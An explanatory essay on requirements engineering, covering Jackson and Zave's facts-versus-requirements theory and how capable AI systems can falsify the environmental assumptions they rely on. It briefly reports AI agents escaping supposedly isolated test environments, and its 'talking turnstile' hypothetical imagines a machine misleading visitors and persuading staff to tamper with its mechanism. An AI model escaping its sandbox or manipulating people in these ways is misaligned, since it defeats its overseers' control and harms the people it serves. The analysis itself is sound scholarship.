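# Domain facts and requirements when an AI system can change its environment

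## How a specification is derived from facts about the environment

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with what a computer system is for. It involves finding out what the people who will use or pay for a system want, stating it precisely enough to check, and working out what the computer must do to bring it about. Much of the theory comes from Michael Jackson, a software consultant in London, and Pamela Zave, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, who wrote a series of papers together in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they began because they were puzzled by basic questions, such as what control is and what it means to refine a requirement, and felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood these better.

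Deriving a specification depends on separating facts about the environment from requirements. For a gate at a zoo, it is a fact that nobody can push through the gate when it is locked, and a requirement that nobody gets in without paying. The engineer takes the facts as given and works out what the machine must do to meet the requirement. The facts have to hold whatever the machine does, because otherwise the machine might change a fact that its design relies on. A zoo gate is unlikely to do this, but an AI agent that can write to people, spend money or alter an organisation's records may change the habits and rules that its designers took as given. Whether engineers can still separate facts from requirements in such a case depends on what purpose the separation serves.

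The classical account, Zave and Jackson's definitions of 1997, is still in use. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page presents the definitions to software students. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses them as the basis for stating requirements on machine-learning systems, and *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) uses them to measure whether software offers AI agents the same capabilities it offers people.

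### The machine and its environment

The machine is the computer, including both hardware and software, that the developers will build. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, prefer this word to "system", which some people use for the computer alone and others for the computer plus its users and everything around them. The environment is the part of the world that the machine will interact with, and where people will feel and judge its effects. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) lists the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers as parts of a lift controller's environment. The boundary between machine and environment depends on what is being built, so for someone writing an operating system kernel, the other programs on the same computer belong to the environment.

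The machine and its environment affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. For example, the lift controller switching on the motor is a single event in both the machine and the motor switch. A passenger giving up waiting and taking the stairs is a private event of the environment, and the machine has no access to it.

In Jackson and Zave's account, only one side controls each shared event. Control is the power to perform an event spontaneously, so long as nothing else rules it out. The other side may still be able to prevent the event. For example, a visitor to a zoo controls the pushing of a turnstile, but the machine can prevent the push by locking the barrier. The machine can neither prevent nor cause the insertion of a coin.

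A designation pairs a formal term with a careful informal rule for recognising the phenomenon in the world that the term stands for. Jackson gives an example of what can happen without one. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, nobody had defined what "shut" referred to, and a panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve.

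### Two moods and the argument that joins them

Jackson and Zave borrow their main distinction from grammar. A description in the optative mood gives "the properties we would like the machine to bring about or maintain". A description in the indicative mood gives those properties which the environment itself "has, or will have, regardless of the behaviour of the machine". (The words "or will have" are there for a reason: the facts that count are those that will hold once the machine is installed and running.)

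A requirement is an optative statement about the environment. It expresses what the customer wants to be true there and need not mention the machine. A specification is also optative, but it describes the machine's behaviour at its interface with the environment. To derive the specification from the requirement, the engineer relies on domain assumptions, which are indicative statements. Axel van Lamsweerde, a requirements researcher who built on this work, points out in *From Worlds to Machines* that engineers and customers can negotiate over a wish, weaken it or look for an alternative, but can do none of these things with a fact.

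Domain assumptions are necessary because customers usually want effects that the machine cannot directly sense or control. Lift passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the car's position is not a shared phenomenon, and the machine can only switch the motor and read the sensors. Jackson's domain assumptions are that a floor's sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A machine that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, without measuring the car's position.

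Sometimes no such chain of causes exists in the environment. Suppose the customer also wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because nothing at the interface distinguishes one passenger from another. Somebody would have to change the equipment first, which Jackson regards as a different job from developing software.

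The deduction that joins the pieces is the satisfaction argument:

W, S ⊢ R

Here W stands for the domain assumptions (Jackson writes E, and other authors write D), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce the right side from the left. If the environment has the properties in W and the machine behaves as S prescribes, the environment will also satisfy R.

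Jackson insists that this is an entailment, not an implication. Unless it were a tautology, the implication "if W and S, then R" would be another claim about the environment that someone would have to check. An entailment leaves nothing further to check, because R must follow from W and S without any other knowledge of the environment.

*A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), gives the example of traffic lights at a crossroads. The specification is that the lights never show green in two crossing directions at once, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. At many crossroads it is probably true that if the lights work properly then cars do not collide, but that statement leaves out the drivers, and nobody can deduce it from the specification alone. The deduction also needs the written facts that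 drivers obey the lights and that their cars function, and even then it assumes that the power stays on.

Jackson and Zave set three conditions that a statement about the interface must meet to count as a specification. It may mention only shared phenomena, it may constrain only what the machine controls, and it must state the conditions for acting in terms of what has already happened, never what will happen. A programmer can build the machine from such a description without knowing anything about zoos or lifts.

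### The zoo turnstile

Jackson and Zave's worked example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo, described in terms of five kinds of event. The zoo has already chosen the hardware, a coin slot and a rotating barrier with an electrical interface, and still needs software to control it. A visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, after which it keeps turning by itself and nudges the visitor inside. When the locking device is on, nobody can push the barrier that far.

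| Event | What happens | Who controls it | Shared with the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | A visitor puts a valid coin in the slot | Environment | Yes |
| Push | A visitor pushes the barrier to its intermediate position | Environment | Yes |
| Enter | A visitor pushes the barrier fully home and gets in | Environment | No |
| Lock | The turnstile receives a locking signal | Machine | Yes |
| Unlock | The turnstile receives an unlocking signal | Machine | Yes |

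The customer wants nobody to enter without paying. Writing #Enter for the number of Enter events so far, and likewise for the other events, the requirement is that at all times

#Enter ≤ #Coin.

The requirement does not force coins and entries to alternate, because a teacher with a class of children may want to put in a handful of coins first. The customer also wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. No machine could literally guarantee this, since a queue or a police cordon may be in the way. Jackson and Zave interpret it to mean that the machine itself must not stop people who have paid, and at this stage they leave it in plain words. *Unifying Requirements and Code* (Naumchev, Meyer and Rivera, 2016) later expressed it formally in the programming language Eiffel.

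The inequality is not yet a specification, because Enter is not a shared event. In principle, the machine could keep the inequality true by getting visitors to insert more coins or by preventing entries. It cannot make a visitor insert a coin, and Jackson and Zave know of no fact about the environment that would help it do so. It therefore has to prevent entries, and since it cannot control those directly either, it has to act on pushes instead.

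This is where the alternation of Push and Enter comes in. A visitor cannot enter without first pushing, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has entered. The number of entries is therefore always equal to the number of pushes or one behind it:

#Push − 1 ≤ #Enter ≤ #Push.

If the machine can keep #Push ≤ #Coin, then #Enter ≤ #Push ≤ #Coin, and the requirement holds. The condition #Push ≤ #Coin involves only shared events. It is stricter than what the customer asked for, and Jackson and Zave call the strengthening inevitable. After a push, the barrier carries the visitor in, and the machine cannot stop it.

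Visitors control Pushes, however, so the machine needs a way to prevent them, which the lock provides. Jackson and Zave state that if Lock and Unlock signals alternate, starting with Unlock, then a Push can happen only after an Unlock and before the next Lock. They claim nothing about two Lock signals in a row, because they do not know whether the mechanism would ignore the extra signal, jam, or break. The specification must therefore require the machine to alternate its signals. They can then add that when the lock is on and #Push equals #Coin, the machine must not unlock.

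In the remaining case, the lock is off and a visitor has just made the last push that anyone has paid for, so the machine has to lock before the next push. Jackson and Zave work out how long it has from the hydraulic damping of the barrier, which guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a Push and the following Enter, and at least 10 milliseconds between an Enter and the following Push. Two successive pushes are therefore at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the specification requires that the state in which the lock is off and #Push equals #Coin last less than 760 milliseconds.

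The machine does not have to lock at once, and Jackson and Zave think it is better to wait. If another coin drops during the wait, the machine does not need to lock at all. *Model of Jackson-Zave Turnstile Example* (Siegel, 2024) rebuilt the example in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible case up to a chosen size. Alloy found runs in which visitors pay and enter one after another without the machine locking in between.

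The requirement that paying visitors can enter is turned into a specification in the same way. While an unused coin is in credit, the machine must not lock an unlocked turnstile, and it must unlock a locked one within 250 milliseconds.

With that, the argument is complete. W consists of the alternation, the effect of the lock and the two delays. S consists of five conditions on when the machine sends Lock and Unlock. From these Jackson and Zave deduce both of the customer's wishes, though they admit that their steps are too informal to count as a proof. Siegel's check found no violation of either wish with up to four visitors, four coins and thirty steps. (He weakened the 250-millisecond limit to "eventually", so the check does not cover that number.)

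### What fails when a fact is false

Suppose the alternation fails because two children can squeeze through on one push. Then #Enter can exceed #Push, and limiting pushes to the number of coins no longer limits entries to that number. The machine cannot detect this because Enter is not shared, so it counts only one coin and one push. If the alternation fails in the other direction, so that a visitor can push, step back and push again, nobody gets in free. But someone can pay for a push without getting in, so the paying visitor's wish to enter is not met.

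If the lock does not hold, a strong enough visitor can push without a coin in credit. This time the machine registers the push, but by then the visitor is already on the way in. In the keynote *Requirements, Behaviours and Software Engineering*, Jackson (2015) returned to the zoo and asked what makes it such a small problem. Part of his answer was that its domain properties are simple, constant and assumed to hold everywhere, with no sumo wrestlers, fires or earthquakes.

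The delays can change if the barrier's damping wears out. If a visitor can then get through in 500 milliseconds instead of 750, the next push can come after 510. A machine that waits 700 milliseconds for another coin before locking still meets its specification but lets someone in free. A machine that locks within a few milliseconds of the last paid push would still work. Jackson and Zave prefer the machine that waits because it makes fuller use of what they know about the barrier, but it is also the one that fails when that knowledge goes out of date.

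In each case, a correct program produces the wrong result. Van Lamsweerde's example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. He writes that the serious incident may have come from the implicit assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. On a film of water, the wheels may not turn even though the aircraft is moving. *From Failure to Alignment* applies the same warning to machine learning, where the assumptions may also change over time.

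Godfrey and colleagues retell Jackson and Zave's zoo turnstile example with a city park and list several facts that the original left out: the fence is too high to jump and too deep to burrow under, the power is always on, and the coin slot never fills up. In Jackson and Zave's version, an Enter event is by designation a passage through the barrier, so someone who climbs over the fence does not produce one. The formal requirement still holds, even though the zoo loses its fee. An error in a satisfaction argument can be visible only if it concerns something that the argument's designations refer to.

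*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), which applies Jackson's ideas to AI agents, describes conventional development as optimistic because developers could assume that the world would react as designed to a correct command. On this view, they can no longer assume this with agents. The description is somewhat unfair to the turnstile example, since Jackson and Zave wrote down each reaction of the world that they needed, in a form that observation could refute. However, the threats considered so far, such as children, wrestlers and worn hydraulics, all come from outside the machine. The machine itself could disrupt the mechanism only by sending lock signals in an irregular sequence. Jackson and Zave therefore made the fact about the mechanism conditional on a regular sequence and required the machine to produce one.

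### The patient monitor

Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave condensed the theory in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000), which also sets out conditions for the consistency of its parts. Their example, a hospital monitor, is better than the turnstile for thinking about machines that affect people, because one of its facts is about what people do.

The hospital wants a nurse to receive a warning if a patient's heartbeat stops. The machine has a sensor that picks up sound from the patient's chest and a buzzer at the nurses' station. Its specification is to sound the buzzer when the chest sound stays below a set level for a set time. Connecting this specification to what the hospital wants takes two domain assumptions, that the chest sound stays below that level for that time when a heart stops, and that a nurse is always near enough to hear the buzzer. The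 hospital can then deduce that if a patient's heart stops, the chest sound will drop, the buzzer will sound, and a nurse will hear it. Without the assumption about the nurse, it can deduce only that the buzzer will sound.

Both assumptions belong to W and play the same role in the argument. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties, which hold because of natural laws, from expectations, which prescribe how people or other parts of the world should behave but which the machine cannot enforce. By this distinction, the link between a heartbeat and its sound is close to a natural law, while the assumption that a nurse will be within earshot is an expectation. It holds as long as somebody arranges the shifts and the staff keep to them.

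Whether a statement is a fact or a requirement depends on which machine is being built. "There is always a nurse near enough to hear the buzzer" is a fact about the hospital, but it could be a requirement for a program that draws up the nurses' rota. Jackson and Zave label the mood of each statement separately instead of expressing it through grammar, using IND for indicative (a fact) and OPT for optative (a wish). One of their two reasons is that moods change. Once a system is installed and works, "the wishes come true" and its optative descriptions become indicative, and it would be very inconvenient to have to rewrite them all. For example, "entries never exceed payments" was a wish while the turnstile controller was being developed, but once the turnstile is in service, the author of the zoo's accounting software can rely on it as a fact.

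## What it means for a fact to hold regardless of the machine

The classical account allows for the world to change when the machine arrives. In his 1997 paper, Jackson writes that a new system almost always changes its environment significantly, and that the facts should describe the environment as it will be when the system is in operation. If a zoo replaces the keeper at its gate with a turnstile, the engineer needs to know how visitors behave at a turnstile rather than how they behaved with the keeper.

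Facts and requirements therefore both describe the environment while the machine is running, rather than one describing it before and the other after. Jackson separates them by what makes them true. The environment guarantees the facts, while the machine has to guarantee the requirements. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes the world-as-is, before anyone builds the machine, from the world-to-be, in which it operates. His example is a program that releases a car's handbrake automatically. He adds that engineers may also have to think about a later world, in which drivers have got used to the automatic handbrake and want something more.

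Writing down the facts is then partly prediction. Jackson calls traffic patterns and human habits and skills notoriously hard to predict, and he accepts that if a prediction fails, the engineer has relied on statements that eventually prove false.

Yet Jackson also defines a fact as something we know to be true irrespective of the machine's properties and behaviour. This fits the rest of his account as long as the change comes from having a turnstile at all, and not from the program that runs it. Visitors will queue and look for coins whichever program controls the lock. But drivers choose their routes partly by how long the lights keep them waiting, which depends on the program. A description of the traffic with the new lights in operation therefore describes traffic under one particular program, so it may be true, but not irrespective of the machine's behaviour.

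### Three readings of a domain assumption

The hospital's patient monitor relies on a nurse always being near enough to hear the buzzer. This assumption could mean at least three things. In the table, a behaviour is "open to the machine" if the machine could produce it through its interface, whether or not its program ever does.

| Reading | The assumption is true if it holds... | For the nurse and the buzzer |
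|---|---|---|
| Present | in the environment today | Nurses on the ward now stay within earshot |
| Installed | with the chosen machine running | Nurses stay within earshot once they have the monitor to rely on |
| Invariant | under every behaviour open to the machine | Nurses would stay within earshot even if the monitor buzzed all night for no reason |

An assumption that is true today may be false once the monitor is running if, for example, nurses who trust the buzzer take on work further down the corridor. An assumption can also hold with a good monitor and fail with a bad one, since repeated false alarms give nurses a reason to move away from the buzzer. The only guaranteed inference is from the invariant reading to the installed one, because an assumption that holds for everything the machine could do also holds for what the chosen machine does.

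A fact is within the machine's reach if it would be false under at least one of the machine's possible behaviours. The nurse assumption is arguably within the monitor's reach, even though the monitor can only buzz. If engineers took "regardless of the behaviour of the machine" literally, they would have to drop a fact that the standard example depends on. The example works because engineers trust this monitor to buzz only when it should.

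Jackson and Zave claimed that the turnstile's lock stops pushes only if the machine's signals alternate. That claim is true whatever signals the machine sends, so it passes the invariant test. The simpler statement that nobody can push a locked barrier might fail the test.

### What the deduction needs and what the engineer needs

Whether the deduction W, S ⊢ R is valid does not depend on the world. For its conclusion to be true at a particular zoo, W must be true there and the zoo's actual machine must behave as S prescribes. What visitors would have done with a different machine does not matter, so the installed reading is enough to make the argument sound.

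The engineer cannot begin the argument from the installed reading, because W is used to find S before the machine exists. On that reading, W describes the environment together with a machine that nobody has specified yet, so the engineer would have to know what the machine does to establish the facts needed to specify it.

Suppose a town wants traffic lights where a side road meets a main road, and requires that no lasting queue form on the side road. One car gets through for every 2.5 seconds of green. The engineer counts 100 cars an hour on the side road and gives it 10 seconds of green a minute, enough for 240 cars an hour. Drivers discover that the side road is now a quick way into town, and traffic rises to 300 cars an hour. The engineer counts again and allows 15 seconds, enough for 360 cars, but the better service raises traffic to 400. Each specification was adequate for the traffic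 the engineer had counted, but it attracted more cars than the lights could let through.

The process may settle. If only 450 drivers an hour ever have reason to come this way, 20 seconds of green is enough, since it lets 480 through. The figure of 450 and the setting of 20 seconds are then consistent with each other, which mathematicians call a fixed point. But an engineer who knew from the start that no timing of the lights could bring more than 450 cars an hour could have gone straight to 20 seconds. An invariant fact is useful because the engineer can rely on it before knowing which machine the argument will lead to.

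The drawback is that the specification becomes more demanding. "At most 450" is a weaker statement than "about 100", so the machine has to handle more cases, and the main road loses green time that it might have kept. A turnstile that locks at once involves a similar trade-off.

Another possibility is to keep revising W, S and R together, which *From Failure to Alignment* demonstrates on an automatic braking system for cars. A search program generates scenes in a driving simulator by varying the pedestrian's size and clothing, the direction of crossing and the weather. It found scenes in which the car failed to brake properly, including some with small children and some in bad weather. The developers can then change the system, the requirement or the stated limits of use, and search again.

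The search can expose a missing fact before anyone gets hurt, but the things it varies do not depend on how the car brakes. Real pedestrians might learn that these cars always stop, and start stepping out in front of them. To find that failure, the developers would have to make the simulated pedestrians' behaviour depend on the car's.

### The argument from capability

If engineers want facts that hold under every behaviour open to the machine, then a more capable machine leaves them with fewer facts, or at best the same ones. Write B for the set of behaviours open to the machine, and Inv(B) for the set of statements about the environment that hold under all of them. The argument has four premises:

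1. Engineers who derive a specification without yet knowing what the machine will do may rely only on statements in Inv(B).
2. Making the machine more capable adds behaviours to B and removes none.
3. If B is contained in a larger set B′, then Inv(B′) is contained in Inv(B).
4. A machine that can talk to people, spend money and edit records has behaviours that would falsify many ordinary facts about people and institutions.

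Engineers can therefore rely on fewer facts about the environment as machines become more able to change it. For a sufficiently capable machine, the remaining facts may be too weak to support any useful specification.

Working from facts to specification in one pass requires the restriction to Inv(B). The town with the traffic lights eventually succeeded by trial and error, but that method works only if somebody can observe each failure, the failures are tolerable, and the environment can recover from them.

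If the rest of the environment stays the same, added abilities only enlarge B. Often, though, the environment changes too. If the zoo fits a camera to the turnstile, it alters the environment as well as the machine, and the engineer gains the fact that the picture shows who is at the barrier. A machine with more abilities also has more ways of meeting a requirement. The argument therefore shows only that one of the engineer's resources shrinks, not that capable machines are harder to specify overall.

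Inv(B′) is contained in Inv(B) by logic alone, because a statement that holds under every behaviour in the larger set also holds under every behaviour in the smaller set inside it. Adding behaviours therefore cannot make a statement invariant, and it stops a statement from being invariant only if some new behaviour makes the statement false. For example, if a machine learns to play chess and gains no other ability, the engineer can still rely on the same facts about nurses.

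How many facts engineers can no longer rely on is therefore an empirical question, and a system can make a fact false without persuading anyone. Van Lamsweerde's handbrake program releases the brake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the motor speeds up if and only if the driver presses the accelerator. He points out that the air conditioner also makes the motor speed up, so on a hot day the brake might come off when the driver does not want to move. In a car whose owner never uses the air conditioner, the assumption could hold for years. If the manufacturer then let the handbrake program switch on the air conditioner, the program could make the assumption false without any intelligence or contact with people.

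### A turnstile that can talk

Suppose the zoo gives the turnstile a loudspeaker and a program that can hold a conversation. The turnstile could then encourage a hesitating visitor to insert a coin by saying that the lion cubs are out this morning, or discourage the visitor by saying that the zoo is full. Jackson and Zave's statement that the machine can neither prevent nor stimulate the insertion of a coin would then be false.

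This damages the original argument less than one might expect, because Jackson and Zave used the fact about coins only to choose a strategy, which was to keep people out. The deduction itself relies on the alternation of pushes and entries, the effect of the lock and the two delays. Speech can't change how many people fit into the barrier at a time or directly alter the hydraulic damping. A talking turnstile that obeys the original rules for its lock will still keep entries from exceeding coins, as long as nobody tampers with the mechanism.

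The zoo also could not replace the lock with persuasion, because the requirement is that entries never exceed payments, and persuasion only makes payment more likely. A machine that admits a visitor who has only promised to pay breaks the requirement, even if the visitor pays later.

The customer's other wish, that people who have paid can get in, is more at risk. The original specification protects it with rules about when the machine may lock and when it must unlock. A machine that can speak could tell visitors who have paid that the zoo has closed, and they would go home even though it had broken none of these rules. The rules were sufficient because locking was the only way the machine could stop anybody. Jackson and Zave did not need to list this as a fact about visitors, since it followed from the list of events that the machine controlled. Once speech is added to that list, locking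 is no longer the only way, and the specification also needs a rule about what the machine may say.

Facts that depend on people's habits are less likely to hold regardless of the machine than facts that depend on metalwork. If two children could squeeze through together but normally wait their turn, the alternation holds only because of that habit, and the machine can use its voice to tell a school party to hurry through in pairs. It might also persuade a keeper to prop the barrier open or a mechanic to adjust the damper, which would change the effect of the lock and the 750-millisecond delay.

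The talking turnstile therefore supports the argument from capability, but more strongly for some facts than for others. The engineer immediately loses the fact about coins but can do without it. The mechanical facts remain usable if the zoo can keep visitors and staff away from the mechanism, and that condition is itself a fact about people.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the argument counts too many behaviours. The zoo will install a machine that meets S, so what visitors would do if the machine broke S should not matter. This is correct as far as the soundness of the finished argument goes, because W needs to hold only under the behaviours that S allows. A rule in S against telling visitors that the zoo is closed therefore removes one threat to W.

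But engineers can use this only if they know which behaviours to forbid. Jackson and Zave knew this, and with only two lock signals, their rule that the signals must alternate was easy to state. Listing every sentence that might change how visitors treat a barrier is much harder, and a specification permits whatever it does not mention, as the talking turnstile shows.

The objection also assumes that the machine will meet S. A programmer can check a lock controller against five conditions. For machine-learning systems, *From Failure to Alignment* observes that S is often underspecified, because developers train the behaviour from data instead of specifying it. In that case, S may allow almost everything the machine can do, or there may be little evidence that the machine will do only what S allows.

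A related objection is that a machine able to make a fact false may never do so. A monitor that could send messages to nurses, for example, might never send one that takes them off the ward. This is a fair objection to inferring "W will be false" from "the machine could make W false". The installed reading depends on what the machine does, and many facts that a machine could make false will remain true.

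However, "the machine will not call the nurses away" is a statement about the machine. It belongs in S, where somebody has to verify it, and an engineer who leaves W unchanged and says nothing about the messages has assumed it without writing it down. The machine's inclinations can also be irrelevant. Inspecting the traffic lights' program would not have revealed any tendency to attract drivers, but the lights attracted them by working well.

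The last objection is that the laws of physics hold however capable the machine is. This is true, and van Lamsweerde's classification helps to show how much they cover. Besides domain properties and expectations, he recognises domain hypotheses, which are descriptive statements that engineers do not expect always to hold. His example is that nobody uses a handbrake below –50°.

His classes do not exactly match what a machine can change. Temperatures below –50° are possible, but a handbrake controller cannot produce them, so the machine may be unable to falsify the hypothesis that they won't occur, even though that hypothesis is not a law of nature. A machine may also be able to change a fact that rests on physics. A rising lift travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off because of mechanics, but also because of the particular motor, the load and the state of the equipment. A machine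 that can order replacement parts could change that distance without violating any physical law.

Physical laws alone seldom connect a machine to what its customer wants. Even if a stopped heart always falls silent, the hospital must also rely on a fact about its nurses.

### Fixed and designed environments

Researchers in requirements engineering considered early on whether the environment is given. Jackson and Zave compared their method with a 1991 paper by Martin Feather, Stephen Fickas and Robert Helm. They wrote that their own approach treats the environment as fixed and requires the machine to accommodate it fully, while the 1991 paper emphasised an environment that engineers "design" along with the machine. Jackson and Zave considered both views legitimate but set the difference aside because their comparison concerned how requirements relate to specifications.

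Fickas and Helm (1992), in *Knowledge representation and reasoning in the design of composite systems*, call the second approach composite system design. The designers allocate functions to software, hardware and human agents together. In the hospital, they would give a nurse the job of staying within earshot, just as they give the monitor the job of buzzing. In brinkmanship, one of the techniques in the 1991 paper, designers look for actions that could violate a constraint, add something that can control those actions, and make an agent responsible for controlling them.

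Composite system design is a better starting point for a machine that can influence people, because it does not treat the nurses' behaviour as given. It does not solve the problem, though, because it relies on people deciding during the design how the environment will change. A machine that alters the nurses' habits while running changes the environment after the designers have allocated the jobs, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

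Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over their lifetimes, described that situation in 1980. He distinguished S-type programs, which developers can judge purely against a formal specification, from E-type programs, which mechanise a human or social activity. Adrian Colyer's commentary on Lehman's paper, also titled *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), quotes Lehman's remark that an E-type program "has become a part of the world it models". A full model of that world would have to include the program and the consequences of running it. Easterbrook's lecture slides, *Evolving Requirements* (2004), describe a loop in which changes in the software and changes in the world affect each other.

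Lehman's response was continual maintenance. In *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (2001), Lehman and Ramil warn that programmers build undocumented assumptions into a program, some of which become invalid as the program's surroundings change. They recommend recording the assumptions and reviewing them regularly. They also note that even a component written to an exact specification acquires the properties of an E-type program once it operates in the real world.

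Of the three readings, Lehman gives up on invariant facts and re-establishes the installed reading with each release. Some of his statistical laws of software evolution drew heavy criticism, initially because they came from one IBM operating system, but the loop between program and world does not depend on those statistics. His remedy works only if developers notice that a fact has changed and replace the program before the outdated assumption does serious harm.

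### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to advise governments. They had equations describing how people and firms behaved, and they wanted to know which would still hold after the government changed its policy.

Trygve Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, uses a car to explain the difficulty. By testing a car on a flat, dry road, someone could find an accurate relationship between throttle pressure and top speed. The relationship would be good enough to drive by, but it could stop holding as soon as any working part changed. Haavelmo says that it has little autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a great deal of autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car regardless of what happens in the others.

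Haavelmo also defines autonomy by degree. He considers the class of all structures that might describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation. The larger the part of this class in which a relation holds, the more autonomous the relation is. If the structures are instead the ways the environment could turn out under the different behaviours in B, an invariant fact is one that holds in all of them. Because Haavelmo's definition allows degrees, an engineer can prefer one fact to another even if neither is invariant.

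Haavelmo distinguishes a relation's autonomy from its persistence, which is how constant it turns out to be in practice. Persistence depends on which changes actually happen, so the throttle relationship may hold for years if nobody touches the engine. This distinction is close to the one between the invariant and installed readings, and it explains why a long record of observations can mislead. Haavelmo also shows that two equations of the same form can differ in autonomy, so nobody can tell how autonomous an equation is just by looking at it. He calls building systems of autonomous relations an art that takes factual knowledge.

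In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas used this to attack how economists used their models. The standard method was to estimate people's behaviour from past data, hold it fixed and simulate different policies. Lucas objected that people decide what to do partly by forecasting policy, so a new policy will change the behaviour economists are holding fixed.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect by treating every change in the credit as permanent. Lucas uses their figures, a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent, to calculate the effect when firms know the credit comes and goes.

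A firm that buys $100 of equipment now with a 10 per cent credit saves $10, which is worth $11.40 next year. By then the equipment has depreciated to $85 at full prices. But if the credit is permanent, buyers can also get new equipment at 10 per cent off, which lowers the value of the used equipment by $8.50. The credit therefore makes the purchase more attractive by only $2.90.

Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time and then disappears for five years on average. A firm that buys in a credit year gains the whole $11.40, because the credit will be gone next year and the firm's equipment will keep its full value. A firm that buys in any other year faces a one-in-five chance that the credit will return and cost it $8.50, an expected loss of $1.70. The difference between buying with and without the credit is therefore $13.10.

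In Lucas's model, the capital that firms want to hold rises in proportion to this difference. The temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one ($13.10 against $2.90), and the ratio is about 7 for a credit that switches on and off every year. Lucas concedes that the 4.5 would probably be somewhat smaller if investment took longer to adjust, as it does in reality. How much firms invest when they get a 10 per cent credit still depends on the government's pattern of behaviour as well as on the firms, just as the number of cars on the side road depends on the traffic lights.

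Lucas writes the parameters of people's behaviour as a function of the parameters of the policy. For requirements, the equivalent would be to write W as a function of S. He also warns that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. By the same reasoning, a hospital that has watched its nurses use the old monitor for ten years may know less than it thinks about how they will behave with a new one.

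The critique has limits. Lucas assumes that firms understand the policy and calculate their best response to it, and he accepts that nobody can reliably predict reactions to policies that people do not understand. Nor does he conclude that everything changes with policy. His calculation holds the rate of depreciation, the productivity of equipment and the firms' wish to maximise their returns fixed under every version of the tax credit. He replaced one supposed fact with others that he had better reason to think the government could not disturb. (Whether a persuasive machine would leave people's aims as undisturbed as a tax credit does is a further question.)

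The philosopher James Woodward later made a similar idea central to his theory of causal explanation. On his view, a generalisation can be explanatory if it stays true under some range of interventions, even if not under all of them. An intervention changes one of the things the generalisation relates, and affects the other only through that change. A statement is therefore invariant only relative to particular changes. For example, nothing a program does with the lock can alter the turnstile's 750-millisecond delay, though a mechanic with a spanner can alter it.

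## Cases in which deployed systems changed the facts they relied on

Good evidence that a machine has changed a fact is rare, because people seldom measure a fact before they start to rely on it. There is enough research to examine three kinds of software closely: programs that help doctors find growths in the bowel, apps that choose routes for drivers, and programs that set prices. AI agents have also escaped from test environments that their developers assumed were isolated, but these were incidents rather than measured studies.

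### Doctors working without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video during the examination and marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

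A hospital that installs this software assumes that if the software breaks down or misses something, its doctors will still find as many adenomas as they did before. This is an assumption about people, like the assumption that a nurse will stay near the buzzer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The centres introduced the AI software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, after which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare how the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months before it arrived and in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

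Before the doctors had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. At those rates, they would miss the adenomas of about 60 more patients in every thousand. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the fall.

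Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using the software. But their own study did not measure attention or record how long doctors spent looking.

The main weakness of the study is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without the software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate by leaving doctors tired or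 short of time. The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas.

The results from the days with the software fit either explanation. On those days, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This is also below the original 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, one would expect a rate of around 36 per cent with the software on. The rate would fall on both kinds of day if the patients were healthier, or if doctors had started to look less carefully both with and without the software.

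If the fall in unaided performance is real, it also affects how researchers should read the randomised trials. Within the second period, the software seems to help, because performance was 25.3 with it and 22.4 without it. But the software may have lowered the unaided figure. In a trial that compares aided with unaided examinations by doctors who do both, the measured benefit could therefore include the recovery of performance that the software had reduced.

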